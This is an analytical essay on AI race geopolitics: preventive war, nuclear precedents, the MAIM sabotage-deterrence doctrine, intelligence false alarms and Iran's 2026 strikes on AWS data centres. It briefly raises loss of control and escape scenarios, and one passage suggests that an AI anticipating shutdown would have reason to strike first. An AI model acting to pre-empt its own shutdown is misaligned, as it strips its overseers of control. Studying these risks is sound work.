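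Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project. When Robert Oppenheimer asked him what risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, Compton set the limit at three in a million. A 10 percent risk would be more than 30,000 times higher. Calculations put the actual risk below Compton's limit, and the first atomic test went ahead.

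Hendrycks and colleagues place this exchange after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when there was no longer a race to win. But Oppenheimer first took the problem to Compton in 1942, when both men feared a German bomb. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. His example suggests that people can stay cautious even under severe pressure. The evidence is rather thin, though, because it comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. The cases also differ because Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, while nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

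### Whether a clear lead would be safer

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety. When everyone knows everyone's skill and *e* is 1, increasing the leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 90 percent to 40 percent. Someone who thinks the race is already under way could reasonably conclude that a close finish is the worst outcome.

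But the model's key variable is the leader's advantage over its nearest rival, which may be another American company. The United States could be seven months ahead of China while its two best laboratories were only weeks apart, and neither laboratory would feel free to slow down. The government could merge them, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to find a single national project most threatening. Merging the companies would reduce the number of teams but could increase the enmity between the two countries.

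The leader would also have to use its time for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat this as an important goal, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. Even a more careful government would not know exactly how long its lead was. If estimates ranged from four to fourteen months, it could safely count on only four.

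Trying to widen the US lead could make matters worse. If the United States speeds up and China does the same, the gap stays the same and both have less time to make their systems safe. If the United States does widen its lead, China could attack, whereas the trailing team in the model can only accept defeat.

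## Why a state that expects to fall behind might attack first

A government that is losing a race can try to end it by force. Its choice depends largely on whether it can make a deal with its rival that will still hold once the rival is stronger.

### Why bargains fail when power shifts

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a "Strongland" with an 80 percent chance of beating "Weakville". If they divide what they are disputing roughly 80 to 20, each gets about what it could expect to win in a war, without the destruction.

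In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational governments fight. One is that a state may hide how strong or determined it is in the hope of better terms, so its rival misjudges it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but no court will enforce them once it is strong enough to demand more. Fearon argued that a rival's growth leads to preventive war only because the rival cannot commit to how it will act once it is stronger.

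The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that if power shifts far enough before two states can bargain again, nothing the rising state can hand over today will make up for what the declining state stands to lose. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that this can happen even when both governments know everything about each other's strength and aims, so better intelligence would not prevent a war that began this way.

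They also think advanced AI would make promises harder to believe. The way the United States behaves while other countries can push back is poor evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. A president who sincerely promises restraint may also have left office by the time the country is strong enough to break that promise, and a Chinese leader's successor may not feel bound by that leader's promises either.

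### A worked example

Two states are disputing something worth 1 to each of them now and 9 over the whole future, or 10 in all. The winner of a war would take everything. The two states are equally strong today, so the declining state would have a 0.5 chance of winning, but that chance will fall to 0.1 after its rival completes an AI project.

War now is worth 5 to the declining state, minus its losses from fighting. If it keeps the peace, the rival can give it all of the present, worth 1. But later bargains will follow the new balance of power, which leaves the declining state with a tenth of the future, worth 0.9. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the declining state does better by attacking if its losses from fighting would be less than 3.1.

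Such a war would be wasteful. If each side lost 1 by fighting, each could expect 4 from war, while an even split would give each of them 5. Both would accept that split if someone could enforce it. But to make peace as good as war for the declining state, the rival would have to leave it at least 3 of the 9 at stake in the future, and by then the rival would have no reason to leave it more than 0.9.

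A smaller shift in power is easier to live with:

| Declining state's later chance of winning | Most that peace is worth | Attack pays if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

A slower decline also gives a state less reason to attack. A future worth nine times the present is equivalent to an endless series of periods, each worth 90 percent as much as the one before. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 by 0.1 per period, the decline would take four periods, and the rival could concede everything in the meantime. Peace would then be worth up to 4.1, and war would be better only if the losses from fighting were less than 0.9.

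Nuclear weapons can restore peace by making war too destructive. If a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm on this scale, and an attack had a 5 percent chance of starting one, the expected harm from that risk would be 5. The declining state would then hold back even though it expected to lose nearly everything.

A limited strike can undo this. A cyberattack on the rival's project might carry only a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, for an expected cost of 1. It would only have to keep the two states equal, not conquer the rival. With a 50 percent chance of success, it would be worth trying at any expected cost below 1.55. A 2 percent risk of nuclear war would raise the expected cost to 2, and the attack would no longer be worth trying. Planners would have to choose between those two risk estimates without any data on how nuclear powers respond to an attack on their AI.

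Katzke and Futerman expect an attacker to try to keep such a war limited. They note that Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

In AI, China has more reason to see itself as the declining state, because American companies lead. But American planners may expect the United States to lose ground to China in shipbuilding, manufacturing or the military balance around Taiwan. If each government believes it will be weaker later, both have a reason to act early.

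The expense of maintaining peace can also cause war, according to Slantchev's lecture notes, *The Causes of War* (2005). If keeping up with a rival cost a state 0.3 in every period, the total would come to 3. Peace between equals would then be worth only 2, and a state might prefer a costly war that ended the competition permanently.

### What automated research changes

Power usually shifts slowly enough for governments to adjust, because building a fleet or an industrial economy takes years. Automated AI research could combine many small shifts into one large one before diplomats had time to negotiate concessions.

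An unforeseen jump in a rival's AI capabilities would leave a state no time to start a preventive war. Delaney thinks a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard in this way, though he would find that surprising given how steady progress has been. The danger is greater when a state expects a jump but doesn't know when it will happen. To be useful, its attack would have to come before the rival's AI can protect itself and its builder. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a Substack newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack and that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war.

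This kind of uncertainty may lead planners to keep putting off a decision, but it can also make them strike too soon. In the worked example, suppose fighting reduces the observer's payoff by 2, so that an attack is worth 3. The observer does not know whether the rival's project will shift the balance of power, and if it won't, peace is worth 5. If the observer can wait for proof without losing the chance to attack, it should always wait. If there is an even chance that the opportunity will pass before the proof arrives, it should attack once it is more than about 78 percent sure that the project will shift the balance. If the opportunity is certain to pass first, that threshold falls to about 65 percent.

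Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about the speed of the AI race. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it pushes developers to cut corners on safety. The commitment problem supports Brundage's view of speed, since a fast shift in power leaves less room for concessions. Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, because secrecy is a separate cause of preventive war.

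### Hidden programmes

A country's power often grows because its government chose to build something. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, shows how a rival's threat of war can change that choice. If the rival could see a weapons programme from the start and would certainly attack it, the government would gain nothing by beginning it. The threat alone would prevent both the programme and the war.

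When a rival cannot see clearly what a government is building, the government may gamble on finishing in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect preventive war only when the rival might miss the programme and the shift in power would be large compared with the losses from fighting.

A state that attacks on suspicion can hit a country that is hiding nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that Iraq had mostly abandoned years earlier. In the worked example, an observer that was about to lose its chance to attack would do so if it was 65 percent sure that its suspicion was right. If its estimates were accurate, about a third of the attacks it launched at that level of confidence would be mistakes.

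AI projects are partly hidden, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not the research inside it. Threats are also less likely to deter AI developers than to deter governments with secret weapons programmes, because a company automates its research mainly to beat other companies and may never consider how Beijing or Washington will react.

A foreign government may still see the result as a state project. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These researchers repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state.

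### A danger that promises cannot remove

The commitment problem concerns what a rival would choose to do with its power. No government would choose to lose control of its AI, so a state that could enforce every promise its rival made would still have to fear that the rival might lose control.

If the rival in the example of two equal states could guarantee an even split forever, peace would be worth 5 to the observer, and no war could improve on it. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the rival's system escapes and destroys the future for everyone, peace is worth 4.1, which is half the present plus an 80 percent chance of half the future. The observer then has a reason to attack if doing so would be certain to stop the project and would lose the observer less than 0.9, even though the rival will keep its word.

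When the observer already expects the rival to dominate it, the same risk of loss of control lowers the value of peace only slightly, from 1.9 to about 1.7, because the observer expected to get little of the future even if the rival kept control. Loss of control therefore matters most between states that otherwise trust each other.

Attacking may be a poor way to reduce the risk, though. A damaged project might move to a secret site, and its staff might rush to finish before the next attack.

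### Fear of being struck first

A pre-emptive attack has a different cause. Each state may strike because it thinks the other is about to attack, even if neither expects to decline.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how fear of being attacked can lead someone to attack first. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other will, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

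The danger depends on the advantage of striking first. If peace is worth 5 to each government, striking first 3 and being struck first 0, a government should strike only if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that its rival is about to attack. If AI-assisted hacking could paralyse the victim's forces and raise the value of striking first to 4, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. A government that saw only a 15 percent chance of attack might put its missiles on alert as a precaution. Its rival would see the alert, become more worried and perhaps cross the 20 percent threshold.

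Fearon (2025) doubts that many leaders would ever think a planned attempt to disarm a nuclear rival worth the risk, even if AI improved the odds of success. He thinks nuclear war is more likely to start in an intense crisis, or in the first days of a conventional war, when leaders might strike because they fear that the other side will.

Taiwan is the obvious place for such a crisis, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China might threaten the island for reasons unrelated to AI, but American officials might suspect that China wanted to cut off their supply of chips. If the United States then prepared to destroy Chinese missiles, Beijing could conclude that an American attack was beginning.

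The state that leads in AI may also strike first. If it expects an attack on its data centres, it has a reason to destroy the missiles that threaten them or disable the networks the attackers would use.

The leading state could also respond to the threat of attack by putting its AI to military use before it has finished testing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. If the leading state expected an attack in three months and still had six months of safety tests to run, it would be under enormous pressure to skip some of them. A rival that threatened the project because it feared a loss of control could make that loss more likely.

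Rendall and colleagues think people and an AI could end up in the same position. People who feared that the AI was about to gain an advantage over them would want to shut it down. An AI that anticipated this would have a reason to act first, even if both sides preferred to cooperate.

### How governments have treated rivals' nuclear programmes

Nobody is known to have gone to war to stop an AI project. Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, because they too were expected to cause a large shift in power and gave rivals time to consider attacking first.

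American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in 1963 and 1964. The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President John F. Kennedy, and in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little, and that air strikes might miss sites the Americans had not found. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

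This fits the theory quite well. The officials expected only a small shift in power, and a war with China would have been expensive. But they also nearly missed their chance to attack before China tested a bomb, and they didn't know it. In late August, American intelligence judged that China was unlikely to test one before the end of the year. Analysts had been looking for a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used uranium.

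The Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after the two countries fought on their border, but did not do so. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such a strike. China already had a few nuclear weapons and limited means of delivering them, so this case is a closer parallel to a strike today on an AI project in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

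Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A single Iraqi bomb could have devastated a country as small as Israel, the reactor was in one known place, and Iraq was busy fighting Iran, so Israel probably risked little by attacking. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid gave new urgency to a drifting Iraqi effort. Foreign governments learned the full extent of the secret programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. A strike on a visible project may therefore lead to a hidden one, which Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests is more dangerous.

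The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel began them on 13 June, bombing nuclear sites and killing leading nuclear scientists, and the United States joined in on 22 June with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, but on strict definitions it was preventive, because American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days.

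Estimates that summer of how far the attacks had set Iran back ranged from a few months to about two years. Inspectors could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is fairly close to weapons grade.

Delaying a project is worth much less than ending it permanently. In the worked example, a strike that postponed the shift in power by one period would raise the value of peace from 1.9 to at most 2.7, so it would be worthwhile only if the attacker's losses from it were less than about 0.8. Bombing an AI project might delay it for a long time if the attack destroyed chips that were hard to replace, but might delay it very little if the developer had copies of its models elsewhere and could rent other computers.

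In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. A country was more likely to do either when the two had fought each other before, when their foreign policy interests diverged and when the other country was highly autocratic.

By these measures, an American government has more reason to consider attacking a Chinese project than a Chinese government has to consider attacking an American one. The two countries fought in Korea in the 1950s and their interests diverge, but only China is an autocracy. But Fuhrmann and Kreps used these measures to estimate how threatened the attacker was likely to feel, and Beijing might feel just as threatened by a democracy that said it wanted to win the AI race.

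The historical cases are better evidence of when governments consider attacking than of what they would do to a nuclear power. States attacked the nuclear facilities of countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and several of those attacks came during a war, such as Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. Governments held back when the target already had nuclear weapons, as China did in 1969.

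### Whether anyone would attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for the research organisation RAND and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to excerpts in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they think the pressure to attack depends on:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
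- how well an attack would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

They think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them careless about losing control of it but also less likely to start a war over it. Fearon doubts that AGI would let anyone conquer a nuclear power, so he sees no good reason to attack a rival to stop it from getting AGI.

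An attack might not work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The attacker could also suffer enormous harm, because either country could retaliate.

Patell and Guest's simple model offers a way to weigh these doubts. In it, a state that does not attack may later face a dominant rival that could take away its sovereignty. The state should attack only if the chance of this, multiplied by the harm it would suffer, is greater than the harm from war. If war would be 40 percent as bad as being dominated, it should attack only when the chance is above 40 percent. But domination would take several uncertain steps. If there were four, each with a 50 percent chance, the overall chance would be only about 6 percent.

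Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The state with the monopoly is stronger than its rival, but it too expects to decline, because the rival may catch up.

The worked example shows how strong this motive can be. A state that has a 0.9 chance of winning today, and expects it to fall to 0.5 once its rival also has AGI, values war at 9 minus its cost. Peace is worth at most 5.5, so the state does better by attacking if war costs less than 3.5, compared with a limit of 3.1 for the weaker state. The leader's new weapons might also reduce the cost of fighting, and it would be acting on a capability it already had, while the weaker state would have to act on a forecast.

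If the United States or China reached AGI first, the other would have to worry about an attack meant to keep it from catching up. A government that expected to be in that position would have one more reason to attack before its rival reached AGI.

The revised version of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* still concludes that war is unlikely. But much of the disagreement is about limited attacks that are not intended to start a war. A government might be quite likely to hack an American data centre even if it is very unlikely to bomb one. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Patell and Guest place at the opposite extreme from the RAND researchers, expect some leaders who face a rival's strategic monopoly to consider preventive measures that once seemed unthinkable, starting with sabotage rather than open war.

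Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack on a country that has them. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has none, smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy bombers at several airfields. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, so the raid is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed country would respond to an attack in peacetime.

Rendall and colleagues compare the risks a government might run to stop a rival's AI with those the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, and he blockaded Cuba anyway. But he rejected the air strikes some advisers wanted, and he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis shows that a government will run a very high risk of war over a shift in power, but may also look hard for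 a way to avoid war.

RAND's low estimate also depends on beliefs that could change quickly. Import AI points out that experts who want governments to take advanced AI seriously have to convince them that it could be immensely powerful, and that leaders who believe this are more likely to consider an attack.

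## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's project

A government that fears a rival's AI project can try to deter it by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues build *Superintelligence Strategy* around this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They reason that if every major power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, none will make one. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

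### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival controlled it. They add that sabotage is fairly easy, because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres full of expensive chips. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In their Time article, they more cautiously predict that MAIM "will become the default regime" as governments recognise the danger.

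"Superintelligence Strategy" both predicts mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and recommends it as the safest way to manage the race. Wildeford and Delaney object that the paper blurs the two. States might sabotage each other's projects, as predicted, and still end up at war.

The threat rises in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattacks
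4. physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure that supports them
5. wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis gives two reasons for escalating gradually: it gives the rival chances to back down, and it lets the attacker find out whether milder steps are enough. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence.)

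In AI Frontiers in September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their main critics and listed measures that they think would keep MAIM stable. They say governments should make the escalation ladder known in advance, tie sabotage to specific threats to their security and keep discussing which projects they would not tolerate. Governments should also avoid fortifying data centres in ways that rivals would find alarming, and eventually let each other check what the data centres are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, because each government can make threats by itself.

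### Why MAIM creates pressure to act early

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. A president whose missile submarines will survive an attack can wait for better information and still strike back. MAIM requires a government to act before the rival finishes its project, since afterwards the rival might be too strong to stop.

Suppose a rival would need six months to get from fully automated research to superintelligence. If intelligence agencies take three months to confirm what is happening, leaders take a month to decide and sabotage takes a month to prepare, the government has one month to spare. If the rival needs only four months, the government must decide before its agencies are sure. Abecassis fears that this transition could happen too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, it would take months to years.

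Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and argue that MAIM lacks most of them:

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an obvious red line | Nobody knows which AI advance would provoke a response |
| Governments can see missiles coming | AI progress may be invisible |
| The victim knows who attacked | The victim may not know |
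| The victim's weapons survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | Developers may lose control of AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments have accepted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so nobody's weapons have to survive a first strike. It also does not require knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to be careful whoever is responsible. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They are right that MAIM need not work like MAD, but leaders could wait under MAD because they could still retaliate after a first strike, and MAIM does not give them that assurance.

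Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) predicted in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause an early or mistaken attack, but blame the race to superintelligence for this danger. They think states would attack each other's projects anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give some warning.

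That reply depends on how likely an attack would be without MAIM. If governments are already close to attacking, agreed steps could slow them down. If the RAND researchers who think war unlikely are right, a doctrine under which armed forces prepare for sabotage and developers expect it could create a danger that hardly existed before.

### Whether a rival's progress can be seen

A government that relies on MAIM has to detect dangerous projects without mistaking harmless ones for them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that Hendrycks and colleagues depend too much on watching chips, computing power and data centres. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for instance, American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also overlook a better algorithm. The Chinese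 company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials when it released its R1 model in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

Even a good warning system will often be wrong when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a rival is secretly running a fully automated project in 5 percent of the situations an intelligence agency examines. The agency raises the alarm in 80 percent of those situations, but also in 10 percent of the situations where there is no such project. The chance that an alarm is right is then:

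(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations, 50 involve a dangerous project. The agency detects 40 of them but also raises 95 false alarms. A government that sabotaged the rival after every alarm would attack a harmless project about 70% of the time and would still miss 10 dangerous ones.

How much an alarm means also depends on how suspicious the government was beforehand:

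| Suspicion before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |

In the earlier example of a state about to lose its chance to attack, attacking made sense once the state was about 65 percent sure. One alarm would push a government that began with a suspicion of 20 percent past that threshold but leave one that began at 5 percent far below it, so the same report could lead only the first to attack.

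A second alarm from an independent source would raise the 30 percent to about 77 percent. But two agencies that study the same satellite photographs are not independent and may make the same mistake. Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. If an agency reviewed a harmless rival every month, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it would have about a 72 percent chance of raising at least one in a year.

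The escalation ladder lets a government take a small step on weak evidence, such as more spying after a first alarm, and save the dangerous steps until it is surer. Arnold points out that spying has its own dangers, because a spy who can see enough to judge a rival's progress can probably steal enough to speed up a project at home, and the rival cannot tell which the spy is there to do. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that stealing a model is a way of maiming a project, because it narrows the leader's advantage. But the theft would also spread a dangerous system to a second country.

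China may find it easier than the United States to see what its rival is doing. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax" and expects Chinese ones to be much harder to infiltrate. China's leading companies publish many of their models, which gives foreigners a good view of those models but not of anything the companies keep back. If the United States sees less, it may have to act on weaker evidence or wait longer than China would.

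### Where the red line lies

A red line is the point at which a threat takes effect. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at an "intelligence recursion," the strategy's term for fully autonomous AI research.

Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. He also expects developers to use salami slicing, approaching the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research that Claude leads had reached 26 percent by August 2026. If it rose to 50 percent and then to 90, a Chinese official would struggle to name the month in which the company had crossed a line. METR and Anthropic had far better access than any foreign government, and they still disagreed about when the company had reached its own line.

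Moving the line earlier creates different problems. Abecassis notes that AI tends to improve at many things together, so a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. A ban on dangerous abilities could therefore cover useful products. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after its main training.

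Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Courts also enforce laws with imprecise standards, such as requiring people to be "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would ever be shot down.

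These examples involve acts that the offender can usually recognise. A government knows when it is about to attack a power grid. An AI company tries to improve its research every day, mostly for commercial reasons, and might not know that a foreign military had begun to see its progress as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, if talks fail, a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far. But covert sabotage may look like an ordinary fault. The company might repair the damage and carry on without realising it had been warned, and the saboteur might conclude that the company had ignored the warning.

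Abecassis would prefer a line that foreign governments can observe more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or on how many of them one data centre may contain. Such limits would also prevent or delay many benefits of AI unrelated to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines, once governments can check each other's projects. Abecassis argues that the original strategy is circular, because a state is supposed to win the right to inspect its rival by threatening sabotage, but must already be able to detect a violation for the threat to be believable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with espionage and develop into inspection later. Governments would then rely on their weakest information in the early years of MAIM, before they had learned how their rivals respond.

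### Whether sabotage lasts long enough

Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a determined state little reason to stop. A state that carries on may lose its project to sabotage, but it would also lose the project by stopping voluntarily, and carrying on gives it some chance of succeeding.

Suppose that stopping its project is worth 0 to a state, achieving superintelligence is worth 10, and sabotage fails one time in five. If successful sabotage does the state no harm beyond ending the project, continuing has an expected value of 2, so the state continues. To deter it, successful sabotage must do additional harm worth more than 2.5. If sabotage failed only one time in twenty, additional harm of a little over 0.5 would be enough.

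Strategists call a threat to make an action fail "deterrence by denial", and a threat to make a state suffer for taking it "deterrence by punishment". Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay an AI project, because developers keep copies of their work and can start again. Threats of denial would then be too weak to deter a rival, and governments would have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would make a wider war more likely.

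Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project that it could otherwise have spent on research. A threat aimed at fully automated research could also steer the rival towards safer methods. And if the rival fortified its data centres and ignored every warning, other states would learn more about its intentions. These benefits may be real, but they are smaller than the benefit of preventing a bid for dominance.

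The best-known example of sabotage by computer is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created it, although neither has officially admitted this. Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

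Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at eighteen months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of any effect was inconclusive and the attack might even have helped Iran. By 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as when Stuxnet struck.

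A two-year delay would matter a great deal in AI, where Epoch AI put China's average lag behind the United States at seven months. But sabotage that works once may not work again, because the victim learns from it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold back destabilising projects for some years, until governments can set up something more reliable. If each act of sabotage delayed a project by six months, a state would need ten successes to delay it by five years. With a 90 percent chance of success each time, the chance that all ten would work is about 35 percent.

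### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In 2026 Iran showed that a country can put a large commercial data centre out of action for months. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

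The drones caused structural damage and cut off power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as local and limited, and reported within days that recovery in the Emirates was progressing. But six months later AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). An attacker that relied on the early reports would have badly underestimated the damage.

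The attacks hurt Amazon's customers much less than its buildings. Local banking and payment services failed for a while, but AWS had 39 regions around the world and told its customers to move their work elsewhere. An AI developer could do the same if it had spare chips in other places, but not if most of its chips were in a single complex. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* notes that AI data centres tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. They are also much more expensive, at an estimated $50 billion or more for each gigawatt of capacity.

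The case provides little evidence about whether governments would carry out a threat like MAIM. According to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military. Their stated aim was not to stop an AI project. Iran was also already at war, and its targets were less than 200 miles away. China would have to reach across the Pacific to hit a data centre in Virginia, and doing so would start a war.

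The reaction in the Gulf is more relevant. BolNews relays a Reuters report that the Emirates is considering changes to a planned five-gigawatt AI complex, including spreading the buildings around the country, putting some of them underground and protecting them with interceptors. MAIM depends on states leaving their data centres exposed, but a successful attack gives every owner a reason to protect theirs.

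### Dispersed computing and better algorithms

A developer might try to escape sabotage by spreading its training over many sites. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centres in 2023. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model using computers on three continents, though this took less than a hundredth of the computing power that outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4.

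A project dispersed across many sites is hard to stop completely but easier to slow down. Suppose a developer divides its chips equally among ten sites and a rival attacks all of them, with an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all ten is only about 11 percent. But on average only two sites survive, and with two sites a training run that would have taken six months takes thirty.

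If the developer used a hundred smaller sites, a fifth would still survive on average, but the attacker would have to hit a hundred places. An attack that large would look like the start of a war, and Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dispersal therefore protects a project partly by making a limited attack impossible.

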